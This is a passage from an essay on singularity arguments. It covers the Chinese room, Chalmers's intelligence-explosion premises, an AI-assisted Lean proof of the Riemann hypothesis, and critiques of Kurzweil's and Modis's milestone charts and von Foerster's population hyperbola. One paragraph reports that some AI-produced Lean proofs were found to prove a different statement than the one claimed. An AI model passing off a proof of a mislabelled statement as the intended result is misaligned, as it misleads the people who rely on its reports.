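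In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that a good map is still a map. Their simplest example is an electronic gate with two inputs, which outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | Neither input true: output false | Both inputs true: output true |
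| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | One input true: output false | One input true: output true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | One input true: output false | One input true: output true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | Both inputs true: output true | Neither input true: output false |

The same logic gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true" and OR if 0 volts means "true". Bishop and Nasuto use this against the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who holds that natural selection determines what an evolved mechanism computes. They answer that selection favours mechanisms that help an organism survive, and the gate helps equally whether it is described as AND or OR.

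The example is correct, but it allows much less freedom of interpretation than Putnam's rock. Even if each wire gets its own code, no relabeling can make this gate compute "exactly one input is true", because that function gives "true" in two rows out of four and this gate gives "true" in one row or three under any labeling. Bishop and Nasuto concede in a note that the number of possible readings shrinks as a system becomes more complex.

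A harder case involves grouping instead of naming. Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. In a simplified version of one of his examples, a gate has three voltage levels. Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. If only "high" counts as true, the gate computes AND. If "medium" also counts as true, it computes OR. Both groupings correctly predict how the gate responds when the inputs change. Ma and Kanai could reply that the three-level description contains both of the others, so nothing physical is left undecided. But someone who thinks the right computation is enough for a mind would still have to explain whether a system that performs two such computations has two minds.

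Bishop and Nasuto propose that nothing matters to a system unless it has to keep itself alive. As evidence, they cite a robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with rat neurons grown in a dish. The robot showed no sign of understanding or agency. This is weak support, because a dish of neurons lacks both a self-maintaining body and nearly all the size and structure of a rat's brain, and the experiment can't show which absence was responsible.

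This dispute doesn't affect the price of computing, since Ma and Kanai and their critics would all expect a better chip to do more calculations for the same money. But it matters a great deal for another of Kurzweil's expectations. Lanier reports that Kurzweil hopes to avoid death by backing himself up on a computer, and argues that people with this hope have to believe that information is real and alive. Their hope depends on the slightly more specific claims that the computer could reproduce the organisation of a brain and that this organisation would be enough for experience. Chalmers's definition makes it an objective matter whether a computer reproduces that organisation. Ma and Kanai defend the idea that computations can be objectively present in a machine, but they leave open whether any of those computations is conscious.

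## Understanding and capability: whether superhuman performance needs meaning or consciousness

Suppose Lanier is right that data mean nothing until someone experiences them. Then a computer understands none of what it processes, and anyone who hopes to live on as a backup copy has a serious problem. It is much less clear what happens to the forecast that machines will outdo people, because it is easy to confuse three conclusions:

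- Machines are not conscious.
- Machines do not understand, because the symbols inside them mean nothing to them.
- Machines cannot outperform people at intellectual work.

Even if machines lack understanding and consciousness, it doesn't follow that their performance is limited. A pocket calculator does long division better than any person without understanding numbers. A critic who infers a limit on performance needs a further premise, that only something that understands a task, or is conscious, can do it well. This premise is false for arithmetic, so the critic also has to say which tasks it is true for, and why.

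### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room, which he first described in 1980, is the best-known argument that computers don't understand. He used it against Kurzweil in *I Married a Computer*, his 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows a rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. The argument runs like this:

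1. A program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. The man does everything that the program does.
3. He still doesn't understand Chinese, because nothing tells him what the symbols mean.
4. So running a program isn't enough for understanding, whether a man or a computer runs it.

The review adds a chess version because Kurzweil had written about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In this version, a man who has never heard of chess wins games by looking up meaningless symbols in a book. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and scored the final positions using about 8,000 factors. Searle thought nothing inside it resembled playing chess, and that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers.

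Searle accepted that Deep Blue won. He also assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but said that these successes were irrelevant to human consciousness and cognition. In his view, a machine can be more intelligent than people in the observer-relative sense that it gets better results, while having no intelligence of its own. His argument therefore counts against uploading, but not against the forecast of superhuman results. He wrote that a perfect computer simulation of a stomach won't digest a pizza, and that a simulated brain is no more likely to be conscious.

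### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil answered in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed that May. He argued that the man is only the central processing unit, one small part of a system, and that the understanding is spread across the whole program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. He pointed out that he himself understands English even though none of his neurons do.

Searle replied that the man has no way of getting from the symbols to their meanings, so neither does the whole computer. This doesn't follow, since wholes often have properties that their parts lack. He had given a better answer in 1980, in which the man memorises the rule book and does all the work in his head. Nothing in the system is then outside him, and he still can't understand Chinese. Defenders of the system can say that the man now contains a second system that understands Chinese without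 his knowing it, which sounds strange but isn't obviously false. Kurzweil's remark about neurons shows only that a whole can understand when its parts don't, not that this one does. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, blamed the dispute on a gap between the intuitions of traditional philosophy and the findings of the new sciences of mind.

Kurzweil also argued that Searle's reasoning would imply that brains have no understanding either, in a longer reply, excerpts of which Angelica (2001) posted to an email list. Searle's letter contains an answer to this, which is that we know brains cause consciousness by specific biological mechanisms, and we don't know this about programs. He allowed that an artificial brain made of something other than neurons might cause consciousness if it had the same causal powers.

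Kurzweil replied to the pizza example that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza. He said he was predicting "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain, not mere simulations. Searle called the phrase ambiguous, because his calculator is equivalent to him at producing answers but not at producing the thoughts he has while working them out. This distinction seems right, and it divides Kurzweil's predictions. Machines that do superhuman work need only be equivalent at producing answers, while a person who wants to survive as software needs that software to be equivalent at producing thoughts.

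Kurzweil, the leading defender of the singularity, wrote in his letter that a competent questioner will quickly unmask anything that doesn't really understand human language. This supplies the missing premise, that performance requires understanding, for at least one task. Kurzweil wanted to use it to argue that a machine that talks like a person must understand. But anyone who accepts the premise and also believes Searle's claim that no program understands can conclude that no program will ever talk like a person. Searle doesn't draw this conclusion because he rejects the premise. Fluent chatbots have since made it difficult to accept both the premise and Searle's claim.

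### Neurons and the circle of empathy

Lanier was more interested in how people should treat machines. In his manifesto, he asks readers to imagine that each person draws a circle around themselves and the things that deserve empathy, respect and rights, more or less as equals. He leaves computers outside the circle. He has practical and political reasons, but says the choice is ultimately a matter of faith.

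Kurzweil asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle. He wrote that computers could already emulate a neuron in great detail, and even a substantial cluster of neurons, so he could not see where Lanier would draw a line between one neuron and a whole brain. He agreed with the roboticist Rodney Brooks that Lanier was "a closet Searlean" who simply assumed that a computer couldn't be as subtle or as conscious as a brain.

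Lanier could easily answer the literal question by saying that people belong in the circle and single neurons, like single kidneys, don't. Gradual replacement is harder to deal with. In Lanier's own story about the meteor shower, a surgeon replaces a patient's neurons one by one with silicon devices, and the patient goes on talking and acting as before. At some point Lanier would have to expel a person who still claims to belong in the circle, and nobody could say when.

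Chalmers uses the same case to argue that experience would survive. If it faded during the operation, the patient would continue to report bright colours while hardly seeing any. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he accepts that this would be strange but not logically impossible, so the case supports the view that the final machine is conscious but does not prove it.

The patient's abilities don't change, however, because the devices pass on the same signals as the neurons did. If Lanier is right that the experience disappears, the operation leaves a machine with all of a person's abilities but no conscious experience. Someone who denies that such a machine is conscious therefore can't consistently claim that high performance requires consciousness. To reject the example, a critic would have to show that no device could do a neuron's job.

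### Defining intelligence by results

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, avoids most of this dispute with a definition. For the purposes of his argument, he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. He uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for machines at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

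1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers adds the condition that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The step to AI++ depends on how well AI can improve AI. For the step to human-level AI, he argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior, and that such an emulation would be AI on his definition.

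Chalmers disagrees with Searle. He thinks that a system that copies the brain's internal computational structure, not just its outputs, also copies the mind. But his argument about the singularity doesn't depend on this claim, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would count as intelligent on Chalmers's definition, but Block thought it plainly wasn't. However, a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ different sequences of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real machine that converses well therefore has to work out most of its replies, whether or not that amounts to understanding. Chalmers openly changes the subject from understanding to performance,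 so his conclusion leaves open whether superintelligent machines would deserve a place inside Lanier's circle.

### People who do deny the capability

Some critics do claim that machines can't match people, but their arguments have little to do with Lanier's point about information. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so is more than any machine. The usual objection is that the mathematician must know the system is consistent to know the statement is true, and nobody can simply see that a very complicated system is consistent. Even if Lucas were right, a machine that couldn't prove a few such statements could still outperform humans on every problem people care about.

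The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer could reproduce human thinking. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't require AI to be a computer in their sense. Penrose thinks the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can follow, but if brains can use such processes, engineers might be able to use them too. In his later reply, Chalmers gives a similar answer to Selmer Bringsjord, who places human thought in a higher mathematical class than ordinary computation. Chalmers adds that the lower class may already contain everything from mice to Einstein, so there is plenty of room for improvement within it.

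A believer in the soul could supply the missing premise most directly. If consciousness is not physical and steers the brain in ways that no machine can imitate, an unconscious machine would have to behave differently from a person. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness isn't physical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger view, though he thinks nobody can entirely rule it out.

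Three of the commentators Chalmers answers name an ingredient they expect AI to lack: understanding for Susan Greenfield, a body for Francis Heylighen and culture for Chris Nunn. Chalmers replies that engineers could give a machine a body and put it among other intelligent systems. On understanding, he says one can define intelligence as understanding and rerun the argument. This reply is less satisfying because the argument then needs the premise that an emulated brain would understand, which Searle denies.

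| | Is running the right program enough for understanding? | Can machines equal or beat people's results? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | No | Yes, for the sake of argument |
| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes |
| Chalmers | Yes, if it copies the brain's internal structure | Yes, probably before 2100 |
| Penrose | No | Not by computation alone |
| Lucas | No | Not in all of mathematics |

### One scale or many

The philosopher Vincent Müller and the technology researchers Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter object that intelligence isn't a single scale. Müller criticizes Kurzweil and Bostrom for writing as if all intelligent agents could be ranked on one. Deep Blue was better than Kasparov at chess but couldn't do everyday tasks such as ordering lunch. Whether it was more intelligent overall depends on how much weight one gives each ability, and no objective fact determines those weights.

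The objection makes phrases like "twice as intelligent as a human" close to meaningless. But a machine that beat everyone at every ability would rank higher however anyone weighted those abilities. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine this way, so his definition doesn't need a single scale, though it sets a very high standard.

Chalmers tries to argue for the singularity without defining intelligence. He replaces it with two narrower capacities, G and H. Systems with more G must be proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it, and people must be able to build a system with more G than they have. H is a capacity people care about, and it must rise when G rises far enough. For example, G might be skill at programming and H some kind of reasoning. If these conditions hold, both capacities will take off.

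This answers the conceptual complaint but makes the argument depend on how abilities correlate. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but Chalmers admits that machines may not show the same pattern. He finds the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. A critic of the single scale can therefore accept an explosion in programming ability and still doubt that it would bring much wisdom.

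### Lowering the bar

Lanier separately argues that a machine might fool the judge in Turing's test because the judge has become less intelligent. Turing assumed it could do so only by becoming more like a person. Lanier thinks people constantly make themselves stupid so that bad software will seem smart, and in this sense, he wrote, "We have caused the Turing test to be passed". He gives the example of people in the United States borrowing money they don't need because the simple programs that calculate credit ratings reward it.

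Kurzweil, who had served on the prize committee of the annual contest Lanier mentioned, replied that the contest restricted conversations to particular subjects and so wasn't the test Turing proposed. This corrects Lanier's example but doesn't answer his argument. When a judge's impression is the only score, a machine can match a person either because the machine has become more intelligent or because the person has become less so.

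The argument has much less force when the score doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Kasparov had every reason to play his best, and the rules of chess determine who won, whatever spectators think. Tests of this kind also help with the related worry that people can't judge minds greater than their own, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. There may be no such check on a superhuman machine's advice about how to live or govern. In his commentary on Chalmers, Dennett raised the broader doubt that human concerns will distort any measure of intelligence people devise. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

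### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The problem had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum converges when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½.

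These zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread out. The result implies that, for any x above about 2,657, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than (√x · ln x) / (8π). For a million, this bound is about 550. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high.

Alpöge set the direction and Claude did much of the technical work over about six weeks, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one of Claude's suggestions, about how long to make a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far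 outpaced me near the finish line". NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece* (2026) reports that Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the problem, said he didn't think any human had come close to finding this proof.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel does the checking by applying basic rules of logic. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another. The Lean community's statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces, says that dozens of people compiled the code and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

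Lanier's alternative explanation doesn't work here. Nobody could have made Claude look clever by being generous, because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap, whoever wrote it. The mathematicians could also confirm that Claude was right without needing to be its equals.

They did have to check which statement had been proved. In *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community warns that anyone can write a complicated formula, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, although it says something else. CzechCrunch reports that mathematicians had recently found flaws of this general kind in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs. It would also be easy to make such an error by accident. In Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, an infinite sum that doesn't converge has the value 0 by convention. Someone who defined the zeta function by the sum alone would get a zero at every number whose real part is 1 or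 less, and could "disprove" the hypothesis in a few lines. Lean's kernel would accept the proof because it is correct for the function as defined, even though that function isn't the zeta function.

Others had dealt with this problem before Alpöge and Claude began. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the two developed the theory of the function for Mathlib and formally stated the hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the statement, and two separate tools confirmed that the new proof established exactly that statement.

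Searle and Lanier can fairly say that people gave those symbols their meaning, but doing so did not produce the proof. In Lanier's story, a hailstorm counts as a program only because of the computer chosen to interpret it. Here people had fixed the interpretation more than a year in advance, in a few lines that rest on Mathlib's definitions, and the proof still had to be found.

Searle could say that Claude, like the man in his Chinese room, manipulates symbols about numbers without knowing what a number is. If so, a system with no understanding made a decisive contribution to a result that people who understood the subject had failed to obtain for 167 years. If Searle is wrong, Claude may understand the mathematics. Neither possibility supports the argument that machines can't do advanced mathematics because symbols mean nothing to them.

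But mathematicians want to learn more from an answer than whether a statement is true. Blumberg, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* about an earlier AI result, asked whether anyone would care if Moses came down the mountain with a tablet that said only "Cancer can be cured". Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled Alpöge's code, said that understanding the details would take a lot more work. NTV quotes Conrey as expecting simpler proofs of the hypothesis, and reports that Alpöge plans to write his argument out properly. A simpler proof may be easier to learn from, but a valid proof can still explain very little. Whether machines surpass people at mathematics therefore depends partly on whether one counts theorems or explanations.

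### Who did the work?

A critic can still say that the understanding came from Alpöge. newmoney's *Λύθηκε το μεγαλύτερο άλυτο μυστήριο των μαθηματικών* presents the proof as "centaur science", in which a person and a machine reach a result neither could have reached alone. The proof is evidence that such a pair can outperform everybody else, but weaker evidence about what a machine can do without a mathematician to guide it.

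In *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, Lanier argued that the most accurate way to understand systems like ChatGPT is as a new form of social collaboration. They combine things that people have written and made, so he thinks of them as tools rather than creatures. He wants developers to trace which people's work mattered most to a given output so that those people can get credit and perhaps payment, which he calls "data dignity". His 2025 essay *Your A.I. Lover Will Change You* extends his older worry about what people do to themselves for the sake of software to romances with chatbots.

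His description suits the Riemann proof in many ways. Claude learned mathematics from what people had written, and the proof rests on a library that volunteers built, which is a good reason to share the credit more widely. But this doesn't limit what the collaboration can achieve, and it doesn't explain why the breakthrough came when it did, because every number theorist had access to the same literature. newmoney reports that only a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI might prove the hypothesis together in about 2050.

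## Milestones in history: whether a list of great events shows acceleration

Kurzweil used lists of great events in history as evidence that change has been speeding up for billions of years. His best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", starts with the first life on Earth and ends with the personal computer, and its points lie close to a straight line. If he interprets the line correctly, the rapid progress of computers since the 1940s continues a much older pattern, and forecasters have far more than eighty years of evidence to use.

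### How the chart works

Each point stands for one event. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. In one version, people invented agriculture 11,000 years ago, and writing and the wheel arrived about 4,900 years ago. Agriculture is therefore at 11,000 on the horizontal axis and 6,100 on the vertical axis. Greek democracy and the Buddha come next, about 2,400 years ago, so writing and the wheel are at 4,900 and 2,500.

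*The Singularity Is Near* prints four versions of the chart. Kurzweil's source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cite scientific papers on individual events in the first version, such as studies of carbon in Greenland rocks for the earliest life. The second version plots the same data on a linear time axis, which crowds nearly all the events together near the present. The third combines fifteen lists, including ones from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The fourth shows a set of "canonical milestones" that Kurzweil took from the physicist Theodore Modis.

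Part of the line follows from arithmetic. The event after any given one on the list has to fall between that event and today, so the wait can't be longer than the earlier event's age, and no point can lie above the diagonal. The canonical list has 27 entries, running from ten billion years ago to five years ago. To cover that span in 26 steps, each step must on average cut the time left before the present by more than half. So a compiler who wants a few entries from every timescale (galaxies, animals, cities, gadgets) will get a row of points just under the diagonal almost regardless of what happened.

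### Lanier's rival curves

Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, objected that Kurzweil had put the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, on the same curve as modern technology, "as if these were all of a kind". He sketched two curves of his own to show how easily someone could choose events to fit a conclusion. In one, a pessimist about space exploration could start with Sputnik, continue through Apollo and the space shuttle to a run of bad luck with Mars missions, and conclude that it was bound to wind down. Lanier had heard opponents of NASA's budget argue this way. He didn't find the extrapolation meaningful, but he thought Kurzweil's optimistic curves relied on essentially the same reasoning.

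His other curve speeds up. It begins with American independence in 1776 and continues with the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. If we date the civil rights struggle by the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the first three gaps are about 85, 59 and 44 years, and the last four movements took off within roughly a decade after that. Lanier, who was nine in 1969, remembered a giddy feeling that society was heading for a singularity around then, and how depressed people were when it didn't come. Extending the curve would have given a bad forecast, even though the events are real and the gaps between them do shrink.

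Kurzweil answers on Edge that the trends become clearer as he adds more points. That is a good defence of his computing charts, and all his examples there are calculating devices. Anyone can work out how much a machine from 1901 calculated per dollar, and adding a machine from 1902 doesn't change the answer. On the milestone chart, however, the height of each point is the wait until the next event on the list, so adding an event in between lowers the point.

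Two of the lists, both reprinted in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), show how much this matters. The museum's list goes directly from the Egyptian pyramids (4,600 years ago) to the voyage of Columbus, about 4,100 years later. Sagan's list has eight entries in the same interval, including the alphabet, the laws of Hammurabi and the invention of zero, so the gaps on his list are only 400 or 500 years.

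From the first dynasties of Egypt and Sumer to the present, the entries in Sagan's list are almost evenly spaced and show no acceleration. This is because Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second stands for about 475 years. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling the calendar slot by slot.

### Always near

Kevin Kelly made a different objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay of 2006 that he reposted in 2026 because he thinks people still suffer from the same illusion. He pointed out that the chart stops about thirty years before the present. The blogger Kevin Drum had continued the line to the present day, and it suggested that the singularity was happening now. Kelly thought this would have happened to anybody at any date. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the graph in 1800, he wrote, and found that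 the singularity was due immediately. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument doesn't depend on him.)

Kelly explained the effect by saying that exponential growth appears as a straight line on a log-log graph, which has two logarithmic axes. This is a mistake. If a quantity x grows exponentially at rate r, then

ln x = ln x₀ + rt

so its graph is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic and time runs along an ordinary axis. This is a semi-log graph. A log-log graph straightens a power law instead. If y = a · T^b, then

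ln y = ln a + b · ln T

On the milestone chart, T is an event's age and y is the wait that followed it. The wait is roughly a fixed fraction of the age, which is a power law with b = 1. The number of events per year is one divided by the wait, so it is proportional to 1/T and becomes infinite at T = 0. Drum's line reached a singularity in the present because Kurzweil measured every age from the present. An exponential would look curved on these axes and would not become infinite at any date.

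Kelly's remark about 1800 still holds up quite well after the correction. Suppose someone in 1800 had plotted the modern list up to the industrial revolution. Agriculture would have been 10,800 years old instead of 11,000, a shift too small to see on a logarithmic axis, and the waits between events would have been the same as today. Only the last point or two would have moved noticeably. A real observer in 1800 would also have added 18th-century events that nobody lists today, which would have straightened the recent end of the line.

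In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil ruled out forecasting from a log-log line. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and said that these graphs were meant only to show that acceleration had occurred. For forecasting he preferred another chart in his book, which shows on an ordinary time axis how many years new technologies took to spread. This is a sensible concession, but it makes the title "Countdown to Singularity" hard to justify, because a countdown implies a forecast.

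He had a better answer to the complaint that an exponential looks the same everywhere. When Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later the network doubled from 10 million to 20 million, and although the curve looked the same, the effect on the world was far greater. So a smooth exponential can have a special stretch, where the quantity becomes large enough to matter. But identifying that stretch requires knowing how large the quantity is, and the milestone chart shows only the time between events.

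Kelly thought his most important argument was that people can't perceive such a transition while living through it. He imagined a caveman telling his friends that they were all talking, and getting only puzzled questions. The example suits language, which presumably developed over many generations. It is less convincing for a change that Kurzweil expects within one person's working life, because people do notice when the world changes greatly within their lifetime.

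### A steady history that looks like a countdown

Recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight, can by itself make the gaps between listed milestones shrink toward the present, as if events were accelerating. Suppose important events always happen ten years apart. Suppose also that a historian compiling a list today keeps the events from 10,240 years ago, 5,120 years ago, and so on, halving the age each time until the last entry, ten years ago.

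| Listed event (years ago) | Wait until the next listed event (years) | Share of events in that interval on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 5,120 | 1 in 512 |
| 5,120 | 2,560 | 1 in 256 |
| 2,560 | 1,280 | 1 in 128 |
| 1,280 | 640 | 1 in 64 |
| 640 | 320 | 1 in 32 |
| 320 | 160 | 1 in 16 |
| 160 | 80 | 1 in 8 |
| 80 | 40 | 1 in 4 |
| 40 | 20 | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | 10 | All |

The wait from each event to the next is exactly half the event's age, so on log-log axes the points form a straight line with the same slope as Kurzweil's, although nothing has accelerated. Even with less regular spacing, the points will scatter around the same line if the chance that somebody remembers an event is inversely proportional to its age.

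But forgetting can't plausibly explain the whole pattern in the real chart. The most recent events on the canonical list are about 50 years apart. If equally important events had occurred every 50 years since the Milky Way formed, there would have been about 200 million of them, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them escaped notice. Measures that don't depend on anyone's choice of events, such as the cost of calculation, also show that human history has sped up. But the way someone chooses events for a list can produce the same straight line as real acceleration, so the chart can't show how much of the acceleration is real.

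### Modis counts the milestones

Modis made the most serious attempt to deal with this problem. Critics had told him that an early list, which he drew up with colleagues, might be biased. He therefore gathered 302 dates from thirteen sources and reduced them to 28 canonical milestones, starting with the Big Bang, which Kurzweil later left out. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity that milestone number i adds is

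ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

where I is the common importance and ΔTᵢ is the wait. In this formula, complexity is just the wait turned upside down. Modis didn't measure how complex any organism or machine was.

Using thirteen sources helped less than it might have, because Modis supplied some of the data himself. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent a list of events, but Modis assigned the dates. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the 20th century, and Modis added his own list partly to fill that gap. The most recent entries, which matter most for a forecast, are therefore largely his.

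He also sorted the dates into bins that grow logarithmically wider towards the past. He chose the bins so that each held one cluster of dates, and took one milestone from each cluster. If each bin is about twice as wide as the more recent bin next to it, each milestone will be about twice as old as the next, wherever the dates fall within the bins. The forgetful historian did nearly the same thing.

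Modis then fitted an exponential and an S-curve to his complexity values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. The S-curve fitted somewhat better. In the exponential fit, each wait between milestones is a little less than half as long as the one before: 13.4 years, then 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. These waits add up to only about 25 years, so the fit implies hyperbolic growth in calendar time, with infinitely many milestones by the early 2020s.

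Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reported that the milestones expected in 2008, 2015 and 2018 under the exponential trend had not appeared, and that under the S-curve, the next one was due in about 2033. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) counted five missing milestones by 2021.

This is good evidence against a literal singularity in the 2020s. It is weaker evidence against Kurzweil's own forecast, because the exponential fit leads to an infinite rate of change on a definite date, and Kurzweil had rejected both the infinity and this way of extending the line. The result also depends on Modis's judgement about what counts as a milestone.

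A year later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and dated it to 2023. That is 15 years later than the exponential fit had predicted for the next milestone and 10 years earlier than the S-curve had predicted. He also changed the data, using only 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire. He drew them from 128 dates, including 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and he checked and edited. On this version, the next milestone should come in about 2050.

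Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, sees signs that the intervals between milestones are no longer shrinking so quickly. The last four on his new list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. But his entry for 2023 groups AI with big data and social media, and social media already had hundreds of millions of users before 2010. Counting social media separately could place a milestone in about 2008, when the exponential fit predicted one, and the slowdown would largely disappear.

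When Modis tried his method on a list of 13 transitions by Richard Coren, it put the peak of change at about 1860 instead of 1990. Modis considered the agreement exceptionally good, though he admitted that it was partly luck. A gap of 130 years is tiny compared with the age of the universe, but an error of that size makes the method useless for predicting what will happen between now and 2045.

### Korotayev's date

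Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, extracted a much more exact result from the canonical list. He turned the waits into rates and found that a simple hyperbola fits them:

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year and y is the number of milestones per year. The formula gives about one milestone per century in 1829 and one per thousand years in 29 CE. Its R² is 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Korotayev criticised Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential and for not noticing the mathematical singularity in his own data.

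He then applied the method to a list of 20 turning points by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently of Modis and from entirely different sources. This gave a singularity date of 2027, only two years earlier than the first result.

The R² is less impressive than it looks. The waits span about eight powers of ten, from billions of years to decades, so R² on logarithmic axes would be above 0.99 even if each wait were a random 20% to 80% of the time remaining. The forgetful historian's list would fit perfectly, with a constant of 2 and a singularity in the present.

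The agreement on the date also depends mostly on the last few milestones. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2079 changes its distance from the invention of agriculture by less than half a percent, so the early milestones can't distinguish between the two dates. Panov's final wait is the 41 years from the information revolution in 1950 to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. His constant is about 1.9, so this wait puts the singularity about 77 years after 1950, in 2027. If we skip 1991 and take AI in 2023 as the next turning point, the same calculation gives about 2088.

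Panov and Modis drew on different books, but both compiled their lists in the early 2000s and looked for turning points on every scale from billions of years to decades. These similarities are enough to make two lists resemble each other.

Korotayev interpreted the date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change would gradually slow, and didn't expect anything to become infinite. He was also struck that the best-known formula for world population has its singularity at almost the same time.

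### Friday, 13 November 2026

Population is a fairer test of a hyperbola than milestones are, because nobody has to decide which people are important enough to count. The formula comes from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his two colleagues argued that people differ from most animals because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population can therefore be more productive, which lets it grow faster still. In the simplest version, growth is proportional to the square of the population N:

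dN/dt = aN²

This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a date t*:

N = 1 / (a(t* − t))

They allowed the exponent to vary slightly and fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. The result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The decimal year 2026.87 is Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster said, "Our great-great-grandchildren will not starve. They will be squeezed to death." According to Time, he didn't really believe that the population would become infinite.

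The table compares the formula with modern estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the actual population was above the curve. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell below the curve in the mid-1990s, and the gap then widened very quickly.

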